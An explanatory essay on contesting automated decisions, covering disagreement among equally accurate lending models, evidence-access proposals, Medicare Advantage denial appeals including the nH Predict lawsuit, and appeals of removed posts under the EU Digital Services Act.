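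### When equally good models disagree

Developers make many choices that the data do not determine, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call a group of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

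Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, and 38 approve Anna while 62 refuse her. If her facts support approval, 62 of the models are wrong about her. If they support refusal, 38 are wrong. A model drawn at random from the hundred is therefore wrong about Anna with a probability of at least 0.38, whichever answer is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues state the general result as follows:

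P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

This does not show which side is right, because the bound would still be 0.38 if 62 models approved Anna and 38 refused her. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) likewise treats disagreement among models as a question of whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct.

The 38% bound is the minimum risk of error when a model is picked at random, before anyone knows how it will decide. It doesn't mean that Anna's refusal has at least a 38% chance of being wrong, because she already knows that the bank's model is one of the 62 that refuse her, and those 62 are either all right or all wrong. The bound can show that the outcome depended partly on luck. That seems a good reason for a person to look at the case again, but it is not enough by itself to justify approving the loan.

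The result also holds only if the bank's records about Anna are accurate and the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. The bank should also draw the models at random from all the plausible ones, without looking at her case first, or it could pick a hundred that happen to agree.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often similarly accurate models disagree about the same person. They built 78 similarly accurate alternatives to RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Two of these models, drawn at random, gave the same prediction about a given person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, and most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold.

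If lending models behaved similarly, a report on disagreement would help a sizeable minority of refused applicants but not most of them. But Singh and Castillo note that earlier studies often found more disagreement, and they had restricted their own models in ways that probably reduced it.

One proposal is to settle disagreements between risk models in the inmate's favour, by giving each person the lowest risk score any model produces. Its proponents call this a "built-in appeal" because nobody has to object. In their test, the method wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for the original models. However, it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, up from 17%.

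Under the same policy, Anna would get her loan if just one model out of 100 approved her. A bank could reasonably object to this. Singh and Castillo rely on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and lending has no such tradition. A loan that Anna can't repay would also harm her. And the more models the bank trained, the more likely one of them would be to approve her.

A bank could also remove the disagreement between models. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) took groups of 25 good models and repeatedly compared the pairs in each group that disagreed most. They shifted the predictions of whichever model in the pair did worse on data that neither had trained on, moving them towards the true outcomes and the group's average. On a standard data set about reoffending, this removed more than 99% of the disagreement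 and changed accuracy by less than 1%. They describe the resulting predictions as "more difficult to challenge".

Some of this is real improvement, because the method keeps a correction only if it reduces the model's error. But a mistake that all the models share causes no disagreement, so comparing them cannot reveal it. If all 100 models undervalued people like Anna, the bound would be zero and she would have no evidence of a problem. A bank would also falsely reassure her if it reported disagreement only after reconciling its models.

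An operator might also deny that choosing one good model is arbitrary. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) takes this view, arguing that a model is arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. But it accepts that relying on a single model can still be unfair, for instance when organisations use it repeatedly and at scale. An applicant refused by one bank can try another, but that won't help if every bank uses the same model.

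### Wrong data and missing facts

Wrong data give Anna a much stronger case. Suppose the bank's file includes an unpaid debt of someone else with the same name. If she can prove that the debt isn't hers, and the model approves her once the bank removes it, the refusal contradicts the bank's own method. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the bank could defend the refusal only by questioning the model it relies on.

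In this argument, Anna assumes that the model is right and the data are wrong. She can't comfortably combine it with the argument from disagreement, in which she assumes that the data are right and the model may be wrong. If the model is unreliable, its approval of her corrected file doesn't prove that she deserves the loan, but it still leaves the bank without a reason to refuse her.

To argue that the refusal was based on wrong data, she needs to see her file and find out whether the error mattered. Many errors don't matter. In the American study of credit files, far more people found mistakes than moved into a better risk category after a correction. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend what-if access, which would let her submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the model's estimates. She could remove the debt and check whether the refusal becomes an approval.

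An ordinary counterfactual explanation, like the American refusal notices, exposes such an error only if it happens to mention the incorrect entry. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, suggest that the bank should simply ask applicants to check their records and should rerun the application after any correction. This is cheaper than what-if access, but the applicant has to trust the bank to do the rerun properly.

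Anna's file may also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose she has signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, and the application form has no place for it. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if it changes the decision that the facts support. With E for the extra facts, and e for what they are in Anna's case:

d<sub>X</sub>(x) ≠ d<sub>X,E</sub>(x, e)

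The refusal could be correct given the facts on the form but wrong given everything Anna can show. This argument relies on the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947 as the principle of total evidence. For example, a professor who suspects a student of cheating should look at the student's earlier drafts, even if the detection software can't read them.

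Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that ideal models make no more wrong decisions on average when they use additional facts. As they state it, the result holds for a threshold of 0.5 but can fail for a stricter one. Suppose a bank approves only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. It has 200 applicants who look alike on paper, and 85% of them will repay, so it approves them all and makes 30 mistakes. Then an extra fact shows that 100 of them have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 100 have a 75% chance. The bank approves the safer group, making 5 mistakes, and refuses the riskier group, 75 of whom would have repaid, for a total of 80 mistakes.

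The bank's losses still fall, from 120 units to 95, if a bad loan costs it four times as much as turning away a good customer, which is the ratio that justifies a threshold of 0.8. Extra evidence therefore serves the bank's aims, but it can increase the number of people the bank wrongly refuses.

Anna would submit only evidence that helps her, so she runs less risk. For the same reason, the bank may give her evidence less weight. The bank also has no model that estimates how much a job contract raises her chance of repaying, so she has to argue that it does and someone at the bank has to judge her argument. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. They think banks should be most willing to listen when the model performs poorly or is very uncertain about the applicant.

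Explanations can help with this, even though they prove little by themselves. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model rates a man as likely to develop chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much. Once the explanation shows him which pattern the model applied, he can use his diagnosis to show why it doesn't fit him. Similarly, if Anna learned that her low salary had counted against her, she would know to send the job contract.

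### When the bank's own standard is unjust

Freiesleben and colleagues hold the bank to its own standards because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank should find it hard to reject an argument based on principles it already accepts. But this approach offers little to an applicant who objects to the principles themselves.

Suppose people in Anna's district default more often because lenders have charged them higher interest for decades. If her address is one of the facts on the form, her true probability of repaying may be below the threshold. In that case, her data are accurate, equally good models may all lead to a refusal, and the refusal is epistemically correct. A new job might get Anna a loan, but it would not help her neighbours. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that biased data make this standard problematic and that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds.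 They leave those grounds to research on fairness. Anna would have to challenge what Diakopoulos calls the justification for the decision by arguing that the bank should not use addresses in this way.

Their account also compares decisions without looking at the reasons behind them. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study of two credit-scoring models whose predictions matched for every person in the data. Gender influenced the first model, while the second relied on variables such as income and tax history. On this account, if the second model's decisions about these people were epistemically correct, so were the first model's.

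Huang and Grote's definition of contestability works better in this case. They define it as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. That information may concern a fact that the bank had no right to use. If the model would have approved Anna had she been a man, with everything else unchanged, she has grounds to object without having to prove that she would have repaid.

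This use of counterfactuals differs from recourse, which needs facts that Anna can change, such as her savings. To detect discrimination, she has to vary facts that she mostly can't change, such as her gender, ethnicity or age. A bank that sends her a single explanation is unlikely to choose one that varies these facts, and has an obvious motive not to.

The number of tests needed also grows quickly with the number of characteristics. A model might refuse Anna if only her gender or only her ethnicity were different, but approve her if both were. If each characteristic has only two values, she needs three tests to rule out every combination of two characteristics, and 31 for five. These tests help only if law or policy forbids the use of the characteristic. They would not help Anna if the bank could lawfully use her address, however unfair the results.

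### How much evidence should be enough?

Huang and Grote also require less proof than Freiesleben and colleagues, who are mainly interested in what would justify reversing a decision. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review (the triggering standard) from evidence strong enough to reverse the decision (the overturning standard). Their definition uses the triggering standard, so Anna only has to show a serious possibility of error.

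This difference makes their results less damaging to explanations than they first appear. The contrast between 1,344 and 1,382 marks should be enough to make someone check the decision, even though it doesn't prove that Anna deserves a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues might reply that most models make errors somewhere, so almost any refusal could qualify for review. A sensible rule for review would have to depend on how strange the explanation is and how much the applicant stands to lose.

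Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people need rights to evidence as well as explanations. Someone told that her debts are too high for her income still can't check the calculation, compare herself with similar applicants or test whether a correction would change the outcome. Stewart would let people test the system after an adverse decision. Anna would have 30 days to request access and could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application, which the bank would have to run on the same version of the model that refused her. She would see the scores, how certain they are and how she ranks against other applicants, but not the model's internal workings or its training data.

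Anna would have grounds for an appeal if a change that shouldn't matter turned the refusal into an approval or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. Stewart treats this figure as a starting point for regulators to adjust. He would then require the bank to justify the difference, but not to reverse the refusal. This partly answers the problem with counterfactuals, which is that Anna can't know whether the model was wrong to refuse 1,344 marks or to approve 1,382.

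The parties may still disagree about which changes shouldn't matter. Stewart imagines lenders arguing that an hourly wage is not equivalent to the same income stated by the year, because hourly workers carry different risks. An adjudicator would have to decide whether that is a legitimate reason.

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal and regulatory disputes over algorithms. Among those with a final outcome, people who had some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while people without access won 1 of 11 (or 1 of 13, by another count in the same paper). People with access won more than 90% of the time whether the operator's explanation was good, partial or absent. People lost all four cases in which they had a good explanation but no access.

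These figures are weak evidence that access would help someone like Anna. Lawyers tend to avoid cases they can't prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the category partly measures how good their case already was. One person coded all the disputes. Stewart acknowledges that the data can't show that access causes success. People with full access still lost six cases against online platforms because American law shields platforms from that kind of claim.

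### What access would cost the bank

The proposals differ in what the bank would have to provide.

| Proposal | What Anna would receive | What the bank could object to |
|---|---|---|
| Freiesleben and colleagues | Her recorded data, the level of disagreement among equally good models, limited what-if access, and a chance to submit new facts | Training and vetting many models, exposing trade secrets, and reading everything applicants send |
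| Huang and Grote | A limited number of what-if queries of her choice, with a case worker to help | Paying case workers, and risks to privacy and trade secrets |
| Stewart | Up to 50 queries on the model version that refused her, with scores and rankings | Keeping old versions, running a testing service, and applicants who game the system |

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their demands are burdensome, but reply that a right to contest means little without such evidence. They doubt that an operator who can't provide it should automate the decision at all. In their view, the GDPR arguably gives people rights to this evidence already, although the Court of Justice did not go that far in CK's case.

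Gaming is a serious concern for a bank. Once Anna knows that the model approves 1,382 marks, for example, she can get a loan without becoming any more likely to repay it. Huang and Grote add that people who are already privileged may be better at gaming the model. They also warn that unlimited queries could let outsiders reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information, so they accept a limit on queries even though it makes relevant evidence harder to find.

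Stewart estimates that 50 queries would cover less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical system, too few to work out how it makes decisions. That seems right for the model as a whole, but an applicant may only need to find one weak spot, and groups could pool their queries. Stewart proposes monitoring for coordinated use and, in areas such as fraud detection, allowing access only through licensed representatives. In ordinary lending, the queries also help the bank, because it can fix the weak spots that applicants report.

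Anna may find it hard to use 50 queries well, because she has to guess which facts mattered and may never think of the most revealing test. Huang and Grote's case workers would help because they would know the model and remember earlier disputes. Stewart suggests a standard set of tests that would run automatically on request, with a report in plain language and publicly funded help for complex cases. The applicant would then have to do little more than ask for the tests and read the report.

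The bank could also cheat by running a compliant model whenever it detected a test and a different one for real applications, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run their own unannounced tests and penalize any operator that treats test queries differently from real ones.

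## Health insurance denials in the United States and who appeals them

When a private insurer refuses to pay for an older American's care, the patient or their doctor can appeal. Insurers reverse about four in five of the denials that are appealed, but in 2024 patients and doctors appealed only about one denial in nine.

Medicare is the public health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In 2024, 33 million people received it through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover them. Nearly all of these patients need prior authorization for some services, usually expensive ones. The doctor or hospital asks the insurer before treatment, and the insurer decides whether it is medically necessary.

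### What nH Predict does

Insurers can use software to approve simple requests immediately or to predict how much care a patient will need. For example, nH Predict, a tool owned by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need after leaving the hospital. Even if such estimates are right on average, they will be too low for someone who heals slowly.

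Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before an algorithm determined that he was done. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies most of the allegations but agrees that someone appealed on Lokken's behalf and that his plan did not cover the care he received after the denial.

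Lokken's estate and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors. UnitedHealth says this is a "faulty premise" because the tool does not make coverage decisions.

The court may never have to decide whether nH Predict is accurate. In February 2025 the judge held that federal law ruled out several of the claims, but he let two contract claims proceed. They depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. Because the promise is about who makes the decisions, UnitedHealth could have kept or broken it regardless of the algorithm's accuracy.

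The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement, and how much money the company expected to save on care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended coverage. But it can withhold the tool's source code and the data, rules and medical guidelines behind it, so the plaintiffs probably won't be able to rerun a patient's case.

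By September 2026 the court had not certified the case as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs represent other patients. In its May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may slip. On 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to change its answer and, according to the *Minute Entry* (2026), asked both sides to propose extensions. UnitedHealth wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars damages that would alter a price filed with a regulator.

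### What the official inquiries found

In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report about care after a hospital stay. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) summarizes its finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose every year while the company was automating its process. The Minnesota court cites the report's finding that the denial rate for this care more than doubled after the company began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. The timing suggests the software may have contributed, but because UnitedHealthcare began using both together, the increase doesn't show how much of it was due to the software.

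The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) later examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024 on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy (*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 2026). naviHealth processed half of these requests and denied 14% of those. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%.

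naviHealth denied far more requests for two more expensive kinds of care. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives its denial rates as 73% for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. But UnitedHealth told the Minnesota court in a sworn declaration that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. If that is right, nH Predict can't explain naviHealth's highest denial rates. The criteria its reviewers apply, or the pressure on them to save money, may matter more.

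### How many people appeal, and how many win

KFF, a health policy research organisation, analyses the figures that insurers report to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (KFF, 2026) contains the latest full set. The table adds earlier KFF figures from sources including Axios' *Medicare Advantage plans denied 2M prior authorization requests* (2023) and Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage + prior authorizations*. The figures cover all denials, not only those made with software.

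| Year | Requests | Denied, fully or partly | Denials appealed | Appeals that reversed the denial, fully or partly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 37 million | 5.7% | 7.5% | over 80% |
| 2021 | 35 million | 5.8% | 11% | 82% |
| 2022 | 46 million | 7.4% | 10% | 83% |
| 2023 | 50 million | 6.4% | 11.7% | 82% |
| 2024 | 53 million | 7.7% | 11.5% | 81% |

Appeals became more common after 2019, but the appeal rate has barely changed since 2021. In 2024 insurers denied 4.1 million requests and received about 470,000 appeals, leaving 3.6 million denials unappealed. On appeal, they reversed about 380,000 decisions, or 9% of all denials.

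KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. These figures are not comparable with earlier ones because KFF weighted the averages by each insurer's enrolment rather than by its number of requests. This gives more weight to UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, which receives relatively few requests per member and denies an unusually large share of them. The drop in reversals from 81% to 67% is therefore not good evidence that appeals have become harder to win. The 2025 figures also include no appeal rate, because the new rules don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they receive.

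KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has now sent a document that was missing from the original request. The 81% reversal rate therefore doesn't mean that insurers wrongly denied four in five requests. The "90% error rate" that news reports attribute to nH Predict has the same problem, because the plaintiffs based it on the share of challenged denials that were later reversed.

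The inspector general found that patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities, and that insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7%, according to Becker's Payer Issues. An insurer that reverses nearly every appealed denial is either refusing care without justification or refusing requests that only lack paperwork. If only paperwork is missing, the insurer could ask for it instead of denying the request. Reversal rates must be lower for some other services, since insurers reversed 81% of all appealed denials in 2024.

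### Why so few people appeal

Some people have good reasons not to appeal. They may agree with the insurer, or their doctor may recommend something else. About 27% of denials in 2024 were partial. For example, an insurer might approve 10 of 14 therapy sessions, and the patient may not think the other four are worth disputing.

Others may not understand the denial or know what to do about it. In KFF's polling, a quarter of insured adults had difficulty understanding specific terms their insurer used. Sun Knowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a vendor's article, cites another KFF survey in which many people, including Medicare enrollees, were confused by their coverage and didn't know how to appeal. Confusion may therefore prevent some appeals, but these surveys don't measure how many. An experiment could measure this by randomly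 giving some patients a clearer notice and comparing how many in each group appealed.

Illness and short deadlines make the problem worse. A patient who needs a nursing facility has usually just left the hospital, and she may be in pain or unable to read a long letter. If her insurer stops paying for a stay, Medicare's standard notice gives her until noon on the day before coverage ends to request a fast appeal. She may have to decide within a day or so whether to appeal, while working out where she will live if she loses. If she stays without coverage and the appeal fails, she may have to pay the bill herself. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that plaintiffs in the nH Predict case claim to have paid up to $70,000 for continuing care.

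KFF says appeals can be complicated and time-consuming for doctors and patients. A doctor's office has to find the records and explain why the treatment is necessary, often for a patient who needs an answer quickly.

Patients might think an appeal worth the effort if they knew how often appeals succeed. Since March 2026 insurers have had to publish their reversal rates on their websites, but KFF's researchers could not find some of the reports. CMS has since told insurers that a page doesn't count as public if people can't reach it by navigating the website normally. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of denials also doesn't have to say whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

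### Who appeals less

The Medicare Advantage data do not show whether poorer, sicker or less educated patients appeal less, because insurers report totals for whole contracts rather than individual requests. They do show that appeal rates differ widely between insurers. In 2024 people appealed 19.9% of denials by CVS but only 1.6% of those by Kaiser. Kaiser is an unusual insurer because it generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group. Its doctors may settle disagreements with colleagues before they become appeals, or patients may find it harder to challenge an insurer that also employs or contracts with the people treating them.

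Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires prior authorization for only a few services. Its 2022 figures show that people do not necessarily appeal most often where they are most likely to win.

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
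| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

The few people who appealed over equipment may have had unusually strong cases, but the same pattern would appear if many others gave up on appeals they could have won. An ambulance company that transports a patient several times a week has more money at stake than someone who needs a single brace, and it may also have staff who know how to appeal.

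The inspector general found that insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Many nursing home residents are frail or have dementia, so an appeals process that relies on patients to object seems especially unsuitable for them.

### How a wrongful denial can pay

The objection to relying on appeals is that people who are ill and may have little money have to correct the insurer's mistakes, and the insurer keeps the savings when they don't appeal. The Medicare Rights Center explains that Medicare Advantage plans receive the same monthly amount however much care a member uses. The inspector general worries that this payment method encourages insurers to deny care to increase their profits.

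A simple calculation shows how large the incentive could be. Let S be the amount the insurer saves by wrongly refusing a stay, a the share of wrongly refused patients who appeal, and c the share of those appeals that succeed. After a successful appeal the insurer pays for the stay and also a penalty, F. Its average gain from each wrongful refusal is then:

gain = (1 − a·c)·S − a·c·F

Suppose a stay costs $10,000 and there is no penalty. With the inspector general's figures for skilled nursing facilities, a is 0.18 and c is 0.95, so the insurer gains about $8,300 per wrongful refusal, before the cost of handling appeals. A penalty would have to be about $48,500 per reversal, nearly five times the price of the stay, to remove that gain. If twice as many people appealed and the same share of them won, a penalty of about $19,200 would be enough.

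The real gain is probably smaller, because people whom the insurer has wrongly refused may appeal more often than others, and a patient who goes home too early may end up back in hospital at the insurer's expense. The calculation also doesn't establish motive. AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes the complaint in the nH Predict case, in which the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth relied on patients' reluctance to appeal, knowing that only about 0.2% would do so. UnitedHealth denies the allegations. That percentage is far below the appeal rates in KFF's and the inspector general's figures, although it may cover a different set of denials.

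### Making appeals easier

One response is to help patients file appeals. Doctors can already appeal for their patients, but the national figures don't separate appeals by doctors from appeals by patients, so they don't show how much this helps. Help also doesn't guarantee success. Lokken had someone to appeal for him, and his plan still didn't cover his later care.

Patients and doctors can also use a language model to draft an appeal from a denial letter and medical records within minutes, which should help people who are put off by the writing. It helps less when someone doesn't know they can appeal or is too ill to collect their records. The model may also invent a medical study or misstate a diagnosis, so someone has to check the draft.

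The public data don't record which appeals were prepared with AI, so they can't show whether these tools work. A high success rate among a tool's users would not prove much, since about 80% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeed anyway. A better test would be to offer the tool to a random half of a group of patients with recent denials and compare how many in each half obtain the care. The main benefit might be that more people appeal, even if each appeal is no more likely to succeed.

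Insurers may respond to many AI-drafted appeal letters by using more software to answer them. The letters will probably also include more weak cases, which take up reviewers' time. But if the first decisions are as hard to defend as those on nursing facilities appear to be, insurers could avoid most of the extra appeals by making better decisions in the first place.

### Correcting denials without waiting for patients

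In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal. KFF's 2025 figures are consistent with that idea. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic outside review.

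The comparison is weak evidence, because these programmes cover different people and treatments. UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid without automatic outside review, while Kaiser reversed 40% in Medicare Advantage with it. More importantly, the automatic review begins only after someone appeals. To reach everyone else, a second reviewer would have to check unchallenged denials. Checking all of them in 2024 would have required about nine times as many reviews as insurers carried out on appeal.

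Fining insurers for reversed denials would give them a reason to avoid wrongful denials, but it could also discourage them from admitting mistakes. In 2024 Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials and Kaiser reversed 51%. A fine for every reversal would fall more heavily on Centene, even if Kaiser had only been less willing to correct its mistakes. Fining insurers only when an independent reviewer overrules them would avoid this problem, but an insurer could then avoid fines by conceding every appeal while still denying care to people who don't appeal.

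The official inquiries recommended measures that depend less on individual appeals. AJMC's *Insurers' AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny* lists the Senate staff's main proposals, including audits after a sharp rise in denials and limits on how much predictive software can influence human decisions. The inspector general wants CMS to collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved, and to address whatever is causing so many reversals. CMS did not clearly accept or reject the recommendations on nursing facilities.

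A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. The reports would separate some software-assisted denials from the rest, but would not show which denials were wrong.

In 2025 Massachusetts required the private insurers it regulates to submit detailed figures on prior authorization for each type of service. It then banned prior authorization for many services within insurers' networks, including some that insurers had nearly always approved, such as physical therapy and scans for cancer patients. Patients no longer need the insurer's permission before getting those services, so there is no prior authorization denial to appeal.

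## Appeals against removed posts in the European Union

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, lets people whose posts are removed by a social media platform appeal to the platform, an independent dispute body or the courts. Someone who reported a post that the platform left up can use the same routes. Users win a large share of their appeals, but platforms don't have to follow the dispute bodies' decisions, and compliance varies greatly between companies.

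### One photo, from removal to restoration

In December 2025 a photographer from Czechia challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude photo. Both nipples were blurred, in line with the rules of Meta, Facebook's owner. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the case from that point on. It doesn't give the removal date or mention an earlier complaint to Meta, but the DSA sets out what Meta had to do for the photographer at each stage.

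Article 17 required Facebook to send a statement of reasons no later than when it removed the post. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule that the post broke, any use of automated means, and the ways to appeal. Anyone can check a specific claim such as "Your photo shows an uncovered nipple" against the picture, whereas "Your photo broke our nudity rules" would give the photographer very little information.

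Many users apparently don't get reasons of that quality. Germany's regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2026), received more than 2,000 complaints about possible breaches of the DSA in 2025. Most were about inadequate reasons for platforms' decisions or hard-to-use systems for reporting illegal content.

The photographer could then complain to Meta under Article 20. The complaint is free, and users have at least six months to make it. Qualified staff must supervise the decision. The platform can use software to sort complaints or suggest an answer, but it may not decide by automated means alone.

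Outsiders can't easily tell whether platforms obey this rule. *Rights without reach* (2025) covers 134 internal complaints made by HateAid, an organisation that supports victims of online abuse, about posts its lawyers considered illegal. X took less than an hour to decide 88% of the complaints it received from HateAid. HateAid suspects that X and TikTok rely heavily on automation, though a person can also judge a short post in a minute.

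Facebook decided HateAid's complaints faster in 2025 than in 2024, but a smaller share succeeded. In 2024 it took more than a week to decide half of them, and 37.5% succeeded. In 2025 it decided 94% within three days, and 6% succeeded. Meta had loosened some of its rules in January 2025, which may explain part of the fall, although the law on illegal posts had not changed. The sample is small, and HateAid was asking platforms to remove posts, so the photographer's chances may have been quite different.

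Article 21 entitles users to take a dispute to any certified outside body. The photographer chose Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. It accepts disputes about posts removed in the previous six months. Its forms are available in seven languages, but not in Czech.

Appeals Centre Europe first checks that a dispute falls within its remit, then asks the platform for the post. Its reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights. The platform therefore has to answer for its own standard, like the bank in the account by Freiesleben and colleagues. The reviewers don't decide whether a post is illegal. This excludes relatively few disputes, because the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports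 that 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms.

The reviewers found that Meta's rules allowed the photo and recommended restoring it for users over 18. Meta did so in March 2026, between two and four months after the photographer submitted the dispute. If Meta had refused, the photographer could have sued.

| Stage | DSA article | Time | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
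| Statement of reasons | 17 | No later than the restriction | None |
| Internal complaint | 20 | At least six months to complain; the platform must answer in a timely way | None |
| Outside dispute body | 21 | 90 days, or up to 180 in complex cases | None or a nominal fee |
| Court | 21 leaves this open at every stage | Depends on the national court | Court and lawyers' fees |

The platform pays the dispute body's fees when the user wins. A user who loses doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless she clearly acted in bad faith. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't charge users.

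Its decisions took 65 days on average. That may be tolerable for a photo of lasting interest, but a post about next week's election would be worthless by then. Even then, an outside ruling can still clear the user's record. For example, Appeals Centre Europe ruled for a Romanian user whose account TikTok had suspended for hate speech. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the "strike" against the account, and TikTok complied.

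### What the platforms' figures can and can't show

Platforms must send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. They also publish summary reports twice a year. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two sources for the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025, the first period in which the reports had to follow a common template. The database held 630 million statements from those platforms.

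There is no reliable figure for how many of these decisions were automated. TikTok labelled 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although Meta's summary reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible given that X usually acted on the same day the user posted.

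The two sources also give different numbers of decisions. The table compares decisions that three platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms. It also includes complaint figures from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a page on a personal website that tabulates the platforms' reports for the same six months.

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in its own report | Internal complaints | Reversed, fully or partly |
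|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube, including ads | 49.2 million | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 11.8% |

Appeal rates are hard to calculate from these numbers. Snapchat's complaints, for example, equal 19% of its decisions in the database but 0.7% of the decisions in its own report. Neither figure is a true appeal rate, because some complaints come from people who wanted a post taken down and others concern decisions from an earlier period.

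Across all the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes, including online shops, Maynard counts 45.3 million decided complaints, and platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of them. The Commission counts 165 million appeals since the DSA began to apply, with decisions reversed in 30% of them. The two totals cover different periods and may cover different services, so they don't show that reversals are becoming more common. The overall rate depends heavily on which services are included. The fashion retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that people contested, while Google Search disclosed no outcomes for its 17.8 million complaints.

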